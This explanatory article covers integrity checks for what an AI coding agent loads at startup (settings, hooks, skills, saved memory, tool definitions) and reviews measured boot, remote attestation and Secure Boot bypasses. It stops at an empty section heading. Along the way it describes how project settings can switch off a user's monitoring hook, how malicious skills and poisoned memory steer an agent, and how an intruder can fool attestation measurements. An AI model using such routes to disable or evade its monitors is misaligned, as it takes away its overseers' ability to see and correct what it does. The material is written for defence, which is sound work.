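# Verifying What an AI Agent Loads at Startup: Signing, Measured Boot and Attestation

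## What does an agent load before it starts work, and what would it mean to verify it?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools, such as a file editor or a command line. The program that runs it, called the harness, assembles the text the model receives at each step (its context), runs the tool calls the model requests, and applies permissions. Before the user types anything, the harness also reads settings, standing instructions, tool descriptions and notes from earlier sessions. This startup content influences the whole session, and much of it is in ordinary files that colleagues, outside publishers and sometimes the agent itself can edit.

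Computers face a comparable problem when they start up, because the first programs they load come from storage that somebody may have altered. Engineers use digests and signatures to let a program check a file before using it. They also use measured boot to record what a machine loaded, and remote attestation to let another party examine that record. How much of this carries over to agents is still unsettled. In *Clawed and Dangerous*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and related engineering, and judged signing and attestation to be mature techniques that agent-security research has only weakly adopted.

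### From launch to the first task

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a useful example because the company documents the agent's startup in detail. In the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a developer asks the agent to fix a login fault, using 45 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Before the developer sends this request, the context already holds about 7,850 tokens, none of which the developer sees in the terminal. These figures are representative, and a project with long instructions or many skills will have more. The table lists settings and startup commands first because the harness acts on them itself, then lists everything else in the order it enters the context.

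| What loads | Tokens | Who can write it | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | none | The organisation, the user, project contributors, the harness | Settings for the harness |
| Startup commands | depends on output | Anyone who can write a settings file; publishers of plugins | Code, whose output can become text for the model |
| System prompt | 4,200 | Anthropic; the user can add to it | Text for the model |
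| Saved memory | 680 | The agent; anyone with access to the user's files | Text for the model |
| Facts about the machine and folder | 280 | The harness | Text for the model |
| Names of external tools | 120 | Whoever runs each tool server | Text for the model, with code behind it |
| Names and descriptions of skills | 450 | The organisation, the user, project contributors, publishers | Text for the model, often with scripts and permission grants attached |
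| The user's instruction file | 320 | The user | Text for the model |
| The project's instruction file | 1,800 | Project contributors | Text for the model |

Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* ranks five levels of settings. An organisation's managed settings override all others, except for a few security settings where a stricter value from a lower level applies. The remaining levels, from highest to lowest, are settings given at launch for one session, the user's private settings for the project, the project's shared settings, and the user's general settings. The shared file is stored in the code repository, so anyone whose change the team accepts can alter it. The harness also writes to some of these files. For example, when a user tells it to stop asking about a certain command, it saves that answer as a permission rule.

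Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the harness enforces permission rules, so they bind the agent whatever the model decides. Anthropic describes instruction files and saved memory, however, as "context, not enforced configuration". The model reads them and tries to comply, but there is no guarantee that it will.

Startup commands fit more than one category. They are a type of hook, which Anthropic's *Hooks reference* defines as an action the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in a session, such as its beginning. Their output goes into the model's context, so one line in a settings file can act as a setting, as code and as text. Checking the settings file would cover that line, but not a separate script it calls or output that varies from day to day.

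External tools mostly reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets outside programs, called servers, offer tools. Each tool's definition contains its name, a description and an input format, which the model reads as text. By default, Claude Code loads only the names at startup and fetches full definitions when a task needs them. Skills, which are folders of instructions for particular kinds of work, also load in stages. At startup, each skill's name and description take up about 100 tokens, according to Anthropic. The full instructions load when a task matches the skill, and any further files load after that. Scripts in the folder can run without their text entering the context. A skill may also pre-approve tools for its own use, so Anthropic advises users to review a project's skills before trusting the repository. Verifying a skill at startup would mean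 checking the entire folder, since the name and description that load first matter less than the rest of its contents.

Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's system prompt, so a user has no official text to compare it with and must trust the harness that supplies it. Saved memory consists of notes the model wrote in earlier sessions. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of an index of these notes, whichever limit comes first. In the sample session, saved memory enters the context before the project's instructions.

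### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "hello" into 64 hexadecimal digits that begin 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 that begin 185f8db3. Any change to the input gives an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest as a given one.

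Suppose a project's instruction file has a single line, telling the agent to run the tests before it commits code. The team's lead reads the file, approves it and records its digest. Each time the agent starts, a program computes the digest again and refuses to continue if it doesn't match the recorded one. This check, called pinning, fails if somebody deletes the line about tests. But a person who can replace both the file and the recorded digest can pass the check with any text they like.

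A signature addresses that weakness with a pair of keys. The lead keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the file's digest to make a short value, and anyone with the public key can use that value to confirm that the private key's holder endorsed exactly those bytes. The intruder would now need the private key as well. The program can also accept a new version of the file without a new record, provided the lead has signed it, which suits files that change often. However, old versions still carry valid signatures, even if they contain mistakes that were later fixed.

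### Unchanged, approved, well behaved

People often conflate three separate things when they talk about "verifying" an agent's instructions. Integrity means that the content has not changed since a stated moment. Provenance is evidence of who made the content and how it reached its user. Behaviour is whether the agent will act well once the model has read the content.

A pinned digest lets a user check that content hasn't changed since it was pinned, but gives no evidence of who wrote it. A signature lets a user check the integrity of the signed bytes and gives evidence of their provenance, because it shows that somebody with the key endorsed them. The strength of that evidence depends on who holds the key and what they read before signing. Neither method checks how the agent will behave, so every check would still pass if the lead in the example had signed a line telling the agent to skip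 the tests.

Even sound instructions from an approved source do not fully determine how an agent behaves. Anthropic warns that long instruction files reduce compliance and that, if two files conflict, the model may pick one arbitrarily. Two people could each sign a sensible file, and the agent could then load a combination that neither had considered.

To check behaviour, developers use tools that examine what the content means, and these give estimates. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that searches skills for suspicious patterns and has a language model judge the flagged passages. On a test set of 1,650 skills, about 150 of them malicious, it caught 77 percent of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 17 harmless ones on average. The scanner is useful for screening, but it gives a different kind of result from a digest comparison, which has no comparable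 error rate. Yang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker did not know the scanner was there.

Current products tend to leave all three matters to the user in one dialog box. IBM's coding agent, Bob, asks for a decision before it loads any configuration from a project. Mistral AI's agent, Vibe, lists the files in its dialog but does not analyse them, and the company tells users to review the files themselves. Claude Code records the user's acceptance against the location of the repository. Such a record shows that a person once agreed to trust a folder, but it contains no digest of the folder's contents at the time, so it cannot be used to check whether they have changed. The decision matters because trusting a repository can allow code in it to run before the first prompt, as Datadog Security Labs found.

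### Why the start is a special moment

Some of the content an agent loads at startup determines how it is monitored. A monitor is a check that observes or blocks an agent's actions while it runs. In Claude Code, a user can install one as a hook that inspects each tool call and may refuse it. The user declares this hook in the same settings files that hold everything else, and those settings also include a switch that turns hooks off. Only the organisation's managed settings can turn off the organisation's own hooks. For other hooks the usual ranking applies, and Anthropic points out that a project's value for this switch overrides the user's. Colleagues who can edit the project's settings file can therefore turn off a user's monitor.

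The settings have to be checked by something that runs before the monitor and that the startup content cannot reconfigure. Having the monitor inspect them once it is running would not help much, because whoever altered the settings could also have altered the monitor's own entry, narrowed what it sees, or removed it, and if it were removed there would be no warning. Any such earlier check ultimately relies on a component or key that people trust without a further check, called the root of trust.

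Startup is also when checking is most practical. The content is small and most of it exists before the session, so somebody can approve it in advance and record the digests to expect. Later the agent reads test results, web pages and tool replies, and for much of this nobody could have recorded a digest beforehand.

The result of a startup check can become outdated while the agent is running. Claude Code watches its settings files and applies most edits to the running session, and it also picks up changed skills. When a long conversation fills the context, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary and reloads most startup content. It rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, and that file may have changed since startup. A claim about an agent's integrity therefore needs to specify when it applies and what happens at each later load.

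### Who might tamper

A contributor to a shared project can change its shared settings, instruction file and skills just by getting a change accepted. Claude Code applies a project's restrictions immediately but withholds its permission grants until the user accepts the folder. It also asks the user before the project's instruction file first pulls in text from outside the working folder. But Anthropic notes that Claude Code's trust check does not operate when the agent runs non-interactively, as in automated pipelines. Signatures help against a malicious contributor if only a few reviewers hold the keys. If every contributor can sign, signatures prevent little, though they narrow the list of suspects afterwards.

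Publishers of skills and tools are further removed from the user and reach more people. Yang and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a skill's content in a public registry or code repository, and they cite a February 2026 report of 1,184 malicious packages in one registry, ClawHub, about a fifth of its listings. They also observe that the protocol treats a tool server's reply as data, while the model treats it as instructions. A digest recorded at installation exposes a later substitution. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk for MCP servers that look harmless when a user installs them. But the digest cannot reveal that a package was malicious from the start. If a server runs on its publisher's computer, the user can take a digest of the tool definition but not of the code behind it. Users also cannot assume that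 someone else has checked a server's security. Anthropic, for example, reviews the servers in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security.

The machine's operator is the hardest case for software checks, because someone with full control of the computer can replace the startup files, the recorded digests, the harness and the program that compares the files with the digests, all at once. This may not matter when the operator is also the user. It matters when a company rents computers from a cloud provider, or when a customer wants evidence about an agent that a supplier runs. Convincing evidence then has to come from a component the operator cannot rewrite, which is the purpose of hardware-based attestation.

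The agent itself belongs on the list because it writes some of what it will later read. Claude Code's saved memory is on by default for local sessions, and the model decides what to keep. Even without ill intent, an agent that reads a misleading web page on Monday may save a false "lesson" and act on it on Friday, after the page has gone. Chen and colleagues use the term memory poisoning for the general problem, in which somebody corrupts stored state that then influences later behaviour. Signatures are poorly suited to this case. If the harness signs each note as the agent writes it, the false lesson will pass verification, because the note did come from the agent and nobody has edited it since. A pinned digest is no better, since memory that never changed would be of little use. Chen and colleagues list the integrity of persistent memory among the areas where research is still weak.

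## How do measured boot and remote attestation work?

The checks described so far compare one file with one recorded digest, but a computer starts up by running several programs in turn, each loading the next. An altered program anywhere in the sequence could misreport what follows it. In a measured boot, each program records the digest of the next program where that program cannot rewrite it. Remote attestation then lets someone examine that record from elsewhere. An agent's harness starts only after the boot sequence, so any evidence about what the harness loaded depends on evidence about the machine it runs on.

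### From power-on to a running system

On a typical PC, the firmware on the main board runs first. It loads a bootloader, which loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts everything else. In a measured boot, each of these programs computes the digest of the next one before handing over control.

Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, describe how a Linux machine records hashes of both its code and its configuration as it boots. The firmware hashes a small program called the shim, along with the machine's boot security settings. The shim hashes the bootloader, which then hashes the kernel, the options it will pass to it and a small temporary file system that the kernel needs at first. A script in that file system then hashes the program that manages system services, as well as two security policies that the kernel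 will enforce.

The digests go into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component that sits beside the processor or inside it. A typical TPM has 24 registers for this purpose, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source firmware project. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM combines the old value with a new digest and stores the result:

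new = H(old, digest)

Here H is a cryptographic hash function applied to the two values joined together. The registers that record startup return to their initial value only when the machine powers down. An altered bootloader can record a false digest for the kernel it loads, but it cannot remove its own digest, because the firmware recorded that digest before the bootloader ran.

The code that takes the first measurement is the root of trust for the whole record, and nothing measures that code. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024), in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, point out that if the first measurement is untrustworthy, the entire chain is in question. Thomas and colleagues accept this limit and assume that the attacker cannot modify the firmware.

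### Replaying the log

To see how the rule works, suppose the register starts at 0 and H(a, b) = (31a + b) mod 997, the remainder after dividing 31a + b by 997. This function is insecure but easy to check by hand. Three programs with digests 5, 7 and 11 load in that order. The first gives 31 × 0 + 5 = 5. The second gives 31 × 5 + 7 = 162. The third gives 31 × 162 + 11 = 5,033, which leaves a remainder of 48.

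| Startup | Digests in order | Register after each program |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5, 7, 11 | 5, 162, **48** |
| Second program altered | 5, 8, 11 | 5, 163, **79** |
| First two programs swapped | 7, 5, 11 | 7, 222, **911** |

The final value depends on every digest and on their order. With the toy function, an intruder could hide the altered program. That program leaves the register at 163, but extending the register with 977 instead of 11 brings it back to 48. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a number for a real hash function.

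From a final value of 79, a verifier can tell that something differs from the approved startup, but not what. One register may combine thousands of measurements, so the machine keeps an event log that lists each item and its digest in order. To check the log, the verifier starts from the register's initial value, applies the extend rule to each logged digest in turn, and compares the result with the value in the TPM.

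Suppose the second program has been altered and the register holds 79. If the log lists 5, 8 and 11, the replay also ends at 79, so the verifier can rely on the log. The log's digest for the second program is 8 but the approved one is 7, so the verifier can identify that program as the one that changed. If the intruder has edited the log to read 5, 7 and 11, the replay ends at 48. The mismatch shows that the log is false, though the verifier can't tell which program changed. The log can therefore be kept in ordinary storage, since any edit to it would make the replay disagree with the register.

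Firmware makers spread their measurements over several registers. By convention, most even-numbered registers cover code and most odd-numbered ones cover the matching configuration, so updating one kind of item doesn't change the other registers. Firmware makers also leave out anything that varies from one startup to the next, such as the clock, the fan speed or the number of times the machine has started, because including it would make the correct value impossible to predict. Some of what an agent loads also varies between startups, including its saved memory and the output of its startup commands.

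### Blocking and recording

Secure boot uses the same chain of programs, but each one checks the signature on the next before running it. The next program is blocked if its signature is missing or comes from an unknown key, or if it is on a list of forbidden software. The machine does these checks itself, without a network connection or an outside party. But many versions of a program can carry an accepted signature.

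Measured boot leaves exact evidence of which program ran, but by itself it does not stop an altered program from running. Thomas and colleagues describe attestation as a way to disclose attacks rather than defeat them, and regard it as a complement to mechanisms that block them.

Many machines use both secure boot and measured boot. TianoCore's firmware measures the secure boot settings, the accepted keys and the list of forbidden software into register 7. It also records in that register whether the firmware is in debug mode. A verifier can therefore detect that someone has turned secure boot off, which a disabled secure boot check could hardly report.

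A TPM can also block the use of a key when the recorded measurements are wrong. Thomas and colleagues gave their test machine a signing key that works only if five registers hold the expected values. They then altered each measured item in turn and restarted the machine. Each time, the machine could not use the key, so it could not sign acceptable evidence. This method adds maintenance, because each approved change to a measured item requires a new key or a new signed policy for the old one.

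### Convincing someone elsewhere

An owner at the machine could read the registers directly, but a remote customer or server needs evidence the machine's software cannot forge. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues define the parties to this exchange in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023), an Internet Engineering Task Force document that engineers usually cite as RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier judges that evidence, and the relying party uses the verifier's conclusion to make decisions, such as whether to send the machine a patient's health records.

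With a TPM, an exchange can go as follows:

1. The verifier sends the attester a nonce, which is a random value that it has never used before.
2. The TPM signs the nonce together with its register values. Engineers call the signed result a quote.
3. The attester returns the quote, the event log and a certificate for the TPM's signing key.
4. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then replays the log against the signed register values.
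5. The verifier compares the digests in the log with reference values, which are the digests it expects for approved software.
6. The relying party receives the verifier's conclusion and applies its own rules to it.

The certificate identifies the machine that produced the evidence. As Fedorkow and colleagues note, evidence that some machine loaded approved software is of little use unless the verifier knows which machine it was. The nonce prevents replay, in which an intruder saves a good quote before tampering with the machine and presents it again afterwards.

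A nonce shows when the TPM signed the values, which may be long after the machine measured them. A router that started in January can sign a nonce in June, but the digests in its quote will still date from January. Birkholz and colleagues warn about this gap and make the signer responsible for ensuring that old values are still current when it signs them. They also describe dating evidence with trustworthy clocks, which many protected environments lack, or with identifiers that a central service distributes at intervals.

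The verifier's result can reach a relying party in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the verifier gives the attester a signed result, which the attester can show to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, each relying party forwards the attester's evidence to a verifier. The passport model saves work, but the attester may present an old result, so a relying party has to decide how old a result it will accept.

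Reference values have to come from somebody the verifier trusts, which for a router is normally the manufacturer. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry consortium that specifies the TPM, publishes a format for supplying these values for PCs in its *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification*. A project's instruction file has no manufacturer, so the people who approve it would have to supply its reference value.

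Someone must also act on the result. In *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), the Trusted Computing Group observes that a verifier has no effect on security if it only writes its findings to a log that nobody reads. The verifier must be able to grant or withhold some privilege.

### Measuring a virtual machine at launch

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but shares hardware with others. The provider's hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can ordinarily read and change everything in their memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains one widely used design in detail. In this design, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never has and detects attempts to swap or replay parts of that memory.

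Customers no longer have to trust the provider's hypervisor, but they still rely on whoever houses the hardware not to attack it physically. They also rely on AMD, which makes the chip, its firmware and the keys used to authenticate it.

The AMD Secure Processor, a separate processor on the same chip, measures the virtual machine as the hypervisor assembles it. For each four-kilobyte page of memory, the Secure Processor hashes together the current launch digest, a hash of the page's contents, the address where the page will go, its type and its access permissions. The result becomes the new launch digest. This is the extend rule with more detail in each step, so loading the same page at another address, or in another order, gives a different final value. For some pages, the Secure Processor measures only the location, not the contents. One of these pages contains new secret keys at every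 launch, so hashing its contents would make every launch digest unique.

In a typical launch, the digest covers the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, kernel options, initial temporary file system and starting processor state. It does not cover disks the virtual machine attaches later, code it downloads, or changes made while it runs.

Once it is running, the virtual machine can request a report. The Secure Processor signs the launch digest, the firmware versions and various settings, together with 64 bytes supplied by the virtual machine. Those bytes can hold the verifier's nonce. They can also hold the digest of a public key for an encrypted connection, which lets the verifier confirm that the connection ends inside the measured virtual machine. To commit to a longer document, the virtual machine supplies the document's digest.

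The Secure Processor signs the 64 bytes without checking where they came from. If software in the virtual machine supplied the digest of an agent's instruction file, the report would be evidence only that the software supplied that digest. To conclude that the agent loaded the file, the verifier would also have to judge, from the launch digest and any later measurements, that the software is neither malicious nor faulty.

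A report normally reaches the verifier after the virtual machine has started, so if the hypervisor launched a modified image, that image has already run by the time anyone finds out. SEV-SNP's optional Identity Block works more like secure boot. The owner signs the expected launch digest in advance and gives it to the hypervisor. At the end of the launch, the Secure Processor compares the expected digest with the measured one, and if they differ, the virtual machine never runs.

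### The layers above the launch

Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, distinguish four levels that attestation can reach: hardware, firmware, the kernel, and the remaining software, including applications. They write that the most basic attestations deployed for confidential virtual machines concentrate on hardware and firmware and cover only the state at launch. Cloud providers do not always give customers evidence about the rest. An agent's harness and startup content belong to the fourth level.

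Developers can extend the chain upward with existing tools. The kernel can measure a single digest that represents an entire disk, and Linux's dm-verity feature then checks each block of the disk as the system reads it. A virtual TPM gives the virtual machine its own registers, so measured boot can continue inside it. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) hashes selected files when a program reads or runs them. Depending on its policy, IMA extends a TPM register with the digest, denies access when the digest is wrong, or does both.

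IMA works on files, so it could measure an instruction file when the harness opens it. Text that the harness receives over a network or builds in memory would have to be measured another way. Each added layer also needs its own reference values and a verifier that can interpret them.

### What the verifier has to do

A valid signature on a SEV-SNP report shows only that genuine AMD hardware produced it. Asad and colleagues describe the other checks a verifier needs to make, several of which are easy to overlook.

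Some checks concern the signature. Trust in the other certificates depends on AMD's root certificate, so the verifier should keep its own pinned copy. If it downloads the root certificate each time, an attacker who controls the network could substitute a false one. The verifier should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates and reject reports from firmware older than a chosen minimum version, since old firmware may have known faults.

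The other checks concern the report's contents. The launch digest must match the expected one, and debugging must be off. The 64 chosen bytes must contain the right nonce or key digest, because a correctly signed report with the wrong bytes may be a replay or come from a different exchange. The report also records protective features of the platform, such as whether the machine completed a memory check at startup, and the verifier should compare these with what the deployment requires. SEV-SNP can divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels, so the verifier must also confirm that the report came from the intended level.

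The owner must compute the expected launch digest beforehand from the same components. This works only if building the software twice gives identical bytes. A timestamp inside a program, or a compiler that varies its output, is enough to change the digest. If the owner uses the Identity Block, the report includes the digest of the key that authorised the launch, so the verifier can accept a short list of keys instead of tracking every approved image.

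As with a pinned file, a match doesn't show whether the software is any good. Asad and colleagues write that "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior." The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software digest becomes meaningful when customers can connect it to something real, such as an audit or published code. It also recommends public logs of released software. Nobody has to read such a log, but it prevents an operator from quietly deploying a malicious version and later hiding that it did.

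### A report describes the initial state

A careful verifier still faces some attacks. The hypervisor can block the report, or run older firmware that is still above the permitted minimum version. An intruder who breaks into the virtual machine before it requests a report can insert their own key into the 64 bytes, and the Secure Processor will sign it. The hypervisor may also infer some of what the virtual machine is doing from its timing and memory access patterns. The hardware can also be compromised. Researchers have extracted the root secret from early SEV-SNP chips, which let them forge reports.

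The most important limit for agents is that the launch digest describes only the virtual machine's initial state and never changes afterwards. This limit applies even when the hardware works perfectly and nobody has interfered with the report. Suppose a virtual machine starts from an approved image at 9:00 a.m., and an agent inside it reads its instructions from an attached disk at 9:05. At noon, someone edits those instructions. At 3:00 p.m., a customer sends a new nonce and receives a report with a valid signature, the correct nonce and the same launch digest as at 9:00 a.m. The report would pass the same checks if the instructions had been malicious from the start, because the launch digest never covered them.

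Asking for reports more often doesn't help, because each one repeats the same digest. The verifier needs a measurement by a later layer to check the instructions, and one taken after noon to detect the edit.

### Combining measurements from several layers

Adding later measurements creates another problem, the main subject of the paper by Thomas and colleagues. A program that measures a file depends on the kernel to read it, so an intruder who controls the kernel can give the program a clean copy while the machine uses a different one. The result is then false even though the measuring program is unaltered and works correctly.

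The order of measurements matters. Suppose a machine hashes a configuration file and later inspects the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can leave the good file in place for the first check, swap in a bad one, and repair the kernel before the second check, so both checks pass. If the machine inspects the kernel first, the intruder has to corrupt it in the short interval between the two checks, which is much harder. Thomas and colleagues conclude that a system should measure each layer before the layers that depend on it.

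One attestation prototype ran on a computer that filters email passing from a restricted network to a more open one. In each round of attestation, a tool inspected the running kernel for signs of tampering, and other programs then measured the filter's code and configuration. A round took 5.48 seconds on average, of which the kernel inspection took 5.05. With a round every 15 seconds, the computer processed 1.3 percent fewer messages than it did without attestation. The prototype used a software-emulated TPM, so these figures do not reflect the speed of a physical one.

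The researchers also distinguish programs by how long they run. Their filter starts a new process for every message, so a malicious message cannot corrupt the process that handles the next one. The kernel runs continuously, so they inspect it repeatedly. An agent session is more like the kernel, because text the agent reads early on stays in its context and can influence later steps.

The researchers acknowledge one loop in their design, in which the kernel checks the inspection tool before running it, and the tool relies on the kernel for information about the kernel. In their tests, a corrupted kernel could switch off IMA, after which an attacker could replace the measuring programs with dummies that always return acceptable results. A formal analysis found no other successful attack once the researchers excluded attackers who tailor their methods to this loop and attackers who can corrupt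 the system very quickly at the moment of attestation. They suggest that SEV-SNP's privilege levels could break the loop by letting the inspection tool read the kernel's memory directly while preventing the kernel from accessing the tool's memory, but they have not built that version.

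## How have trust chains in computers failed?

Researchers have documented many ways to bypass secure boot and attestation, few of which break the cryptography. Usually the signatures are valid, but somebody has signed an unsafe program, lost control of a key, or failed to revoke an old approval. An organisation that signed its agents' skills and instruction files would face the same decisions about what to approve and when to withdraw approval.

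UEFI, the standard that PC firmware follows, includes a form of secure boot called Secure Boot. *Signed and Dangerous*, by Matrosov and Pagani of the firmware security company Binarly (2025), sorts attacks on Secure Boot into five types: signed programs open to misuse, signed programs with flaws, leaked keys, errors in the verifying code, and debug or unfinished features.

The firmware keeps an allowed list and a forbidden list, and the forbidden list takes precedence. Each can hold certificates or digests of single programs, and one certificate on the allowed list admits every program signed with the matching key. Changes to the lists must be signed with an update key, and the device maker's Platform Key controls which update keys the firmware accepts.

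Most PC makers put Microsoft's certificates on the allowed list, including one that Microsoft uses to sign other companies' software. Matrosov and Pagani searched a database of over 10 million firmware modules and found 7,157 that recent PC firmware would accept. On average, a firmware image accepted about 1,500 of them, and some accepted more than 4,000. A flaw in any accepted module may be enough for an attacker to get around Secure Boot. The attacker can bring a copy of the flawed module, so the owner need not have installed it.

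### Signed programs open to misuse

The UEFI shell is a command line that runs before the operating system, and technicians use it for diagnosis and repair. It can directly change the machine's memory, including the values that enforce Secure Boot, so a person who controls the shell can switch off the checks on whatever runs next. The mistake in this case was signing a tool that works as designed but is too powerful to run on a locked machine.

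Matrosov and Pagani found 30 such shells that hundreds of devices would accept, 29 because they were covered by device makers' certificates and one because its digest was on an allowed list. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes twelve similar programs in *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026). Eleven are shells and one is a bootloader, and they were signed with the keys of Acer, AMD, Toshiba and other vendors. Each program endangers only machines that trust its vendor's certificate, and an attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to use it.

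The remedy is to put these programs on the forbidden lists of the machines that trust them. The motherboard maker Gigabyte also promised to remove a signed tool from its update packages. AMD declined to assign its shell a vulnerability number because the affected products no longer receive security support, although the shell's signature doesn't expire when support ends. Similarly, somebody might be able to use a signed skill's ordinary functions for a purpose its reviewers never considered.

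### Signed programs with flaws

A signer can also approve a program with a flaw nobody has noticed. Matrosov and Pagani scanned the accepted modules automatically and found a flaw in one that carried Microsoft's signature for outside software. Microsoft responded in June 2025 by adding 14 modules to the forbidden list. Firmware also lacks defences that would make such flaws harder to exploit. Only 2,674 of the 2.3 million modules the researchers analysed used stack canaries, which are guard values that reveal a common kind of memory corruption.

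BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that runs before the operating system, and it exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader. Microsoft released a corrected bootloader, but this was not enough because the old files still had valid signatures and PCs still accepted them. An attacker could therefore put an old bootloader on an updated machine, a technique called rollback.

According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), a machine affected by BlackLotus would still indicate that Secure Boot was active and enforcing, even though it had lost access to its allowed and forbidden lists from the bootloader onwards. BlackLotus then added its own Secure Boot values so that later startups would accept its programs as legitimate. Microsoft and the UEFI Forum, which maintains the standard, published an updated forbidden list in May 2023.

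The security company ESET found a larger set of forgotten files in 2026. These were shims, small bootloaders that let Linux start on PCs that trust Microsoft's certificates. Microsoft signs the shim, which contains the Linux distributor's certificate and uses it to check the next program. This lets distributors release updates without asking Microsoft to sign each one, but it also means that Microsoft's signature on a shim in effect covers everything the distributor signs.

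ESET identified eleven shims, all at version 0.9 or below, that most PCs still accepted. They came from Linux distributions, diagnostic tools, a disk-wiping program and the software of Finland's school-leaving examination board. Developers had corrected faults in the main shim project over the years, but CERT/CC's *Microsoft-signed UEFI shim bootloaders vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) explains that some vendors had made their own versions and never updated them, and that nobody had revoked the old files. Each shim also accepted other programs, from fewer than ten to nearly a hundred. Oracle's shim accepted a bootloader with a flaw, publicly catalogued since 2015, that lets it load unsigned code.

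Microsoft's certificate for these shims expired on 27 June 2026, but this made no difference because Secure Boot ignores expiry dates. It still accepts a program signed with an expired certificate as long as the certificate stays on the allowed list and neither the program nor the certificate has been revoked. Enforcing the date would have blocked sound programs along with faulty ones.

ESET reported the shims to CERT/CC in February 2026, and Microsoft added their digests to the forbidden list on 9 June, three weeks later than first planned. American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many PC makers, told CERT/CC that its products didn't contain the shims but that machines built on its firmware could load them. Most of the 38 vendors CERT/CC lists had made no statement by mid-July.

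More such files may exist. Since 2017, volunteers and vendors have reviewed new shims in a public repository before Microsoft signs them, but ESET notes that no comparable record covers earlier shims. An organisation that signs skills would need to check whether it can list every version it has ever signed, and which of those its harnesses still accept.

### Leaked keys

American Megatrends includes a test Platform Key in the firmware code it supplies, and device makers are supposed to replace it with their own. The certificates for these test keys contain warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST" or "DO NOT SHIP". Many manufacturers shipped products with the test keys anyway, and Binarly named this failure PKfail.

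Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) reports 22 different test keys and almost 900 affected devices. The earliest affected firmware dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024. More than 10 percent of the firmware images in Binarly's collection had an untrusted Platform Key, and the share was only slightly lower, at 8 percent, for images from the most recent four years.

Sharing a test key would be a poor choice even if the key stayed secret, because unrelated companies would depend on the same secret. At least one such key leaked when somebody, probably an employee of a contract manufacturer, published its private half in a public code repository, in a file protected by a four-character password. Anyone with that private key could change the lists on an affected machine and approve their own software. The signature checks would accept that software even though they were working correctly.

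Binarly traced PKfail to generally careless handling of keys. Developers kept private keys in source code, and manufacturers used one key across unrelated products and never rotated it. Dell replaced the test key with its own values in some product lines but not in others, including a desktop model. Binarly advises makers to generate their own keys and keep them in hardware security modules, devices that use a key without revealing it. For machines already in use, CERT/CC recommends firmware updates and points to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the test key.

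A leaked key isn't always simple to replace. Intel's Boot Guard checks firmware using a digest fused into the hardware, which cannot easily be updated once set (Binarly, 2025). This already mattered in 2023, when Binarly found leaked Boot Guard keys in several vendors' products. Anyone who relies on a signed instruction file would likewise have to ask who else holds the signing key and how harnesses would switch to a new one after a leak.

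### Errors in the verifying code

One flaw in the old shims was in the verification itself. Before a shim runs the next program, it should check that the program has an acceptable signature and that nobody has revoked the certificate behind it. A signed program file records the length of its signature in two places. The affected shims used one of these values for the signature check and the other for the revocation check. If the values differed, the revocation check could compare the forbidden list with meaningless data and find no match, while the signature check still passed.

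The shim's developers fixed this about ten years ago and described the problem in the project's change history. But it had no vulnerability number until ESET reported the eleven shims, so vendors with their own versions could easily miss it. The error affects only revocation by certificate, not by digest, and only for programs signed with a certificate built into the shim.

Each check was correct by itself, but the designers wrongly assumed that both would examine the same data. The general remedy is to extract the signature once and pass the same bytes to both checks. An agent could have a similar weakness if one program verifies a skill and another loads it, because the two may interpret the same bytes differently.

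### Debug features left in products

Many makers build a UEFI shell into the firmware for service and support. Unlike the signed shells described earlier, this shell may run without a signature check because it is part of the machine's own firmware. Makers know the shell is dangerous, so the firmware typically removes it from the startup options when Secure Boot is on.

CERT/CC's *UEFI Shell module embedded in SPI Flash* (September 2026) describes firmware from which the shell had not been fully removed. A person with administrator rights could still reach the shell and use it to run unauthorised software. American Megatrends, Cisco, Gigabyte and the firmware company Insyde confirmed that some of their products were affected. Sixteen of the 22 companies listed had not said whether theirs were.

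Gigabyte traced the problem to a logic error and tested a fix that removes every matching startup option. Insyde believes most of its customers are unaffected because they leave the shell out of the firmware areas that run without a signature. That design is sturdier because it doesn't rely on a later step to hide the shell. For an agent, it matters whether the harness or any signed package contains a test mode that skips the checks, and who can turn it on.

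### Why revocation is hard

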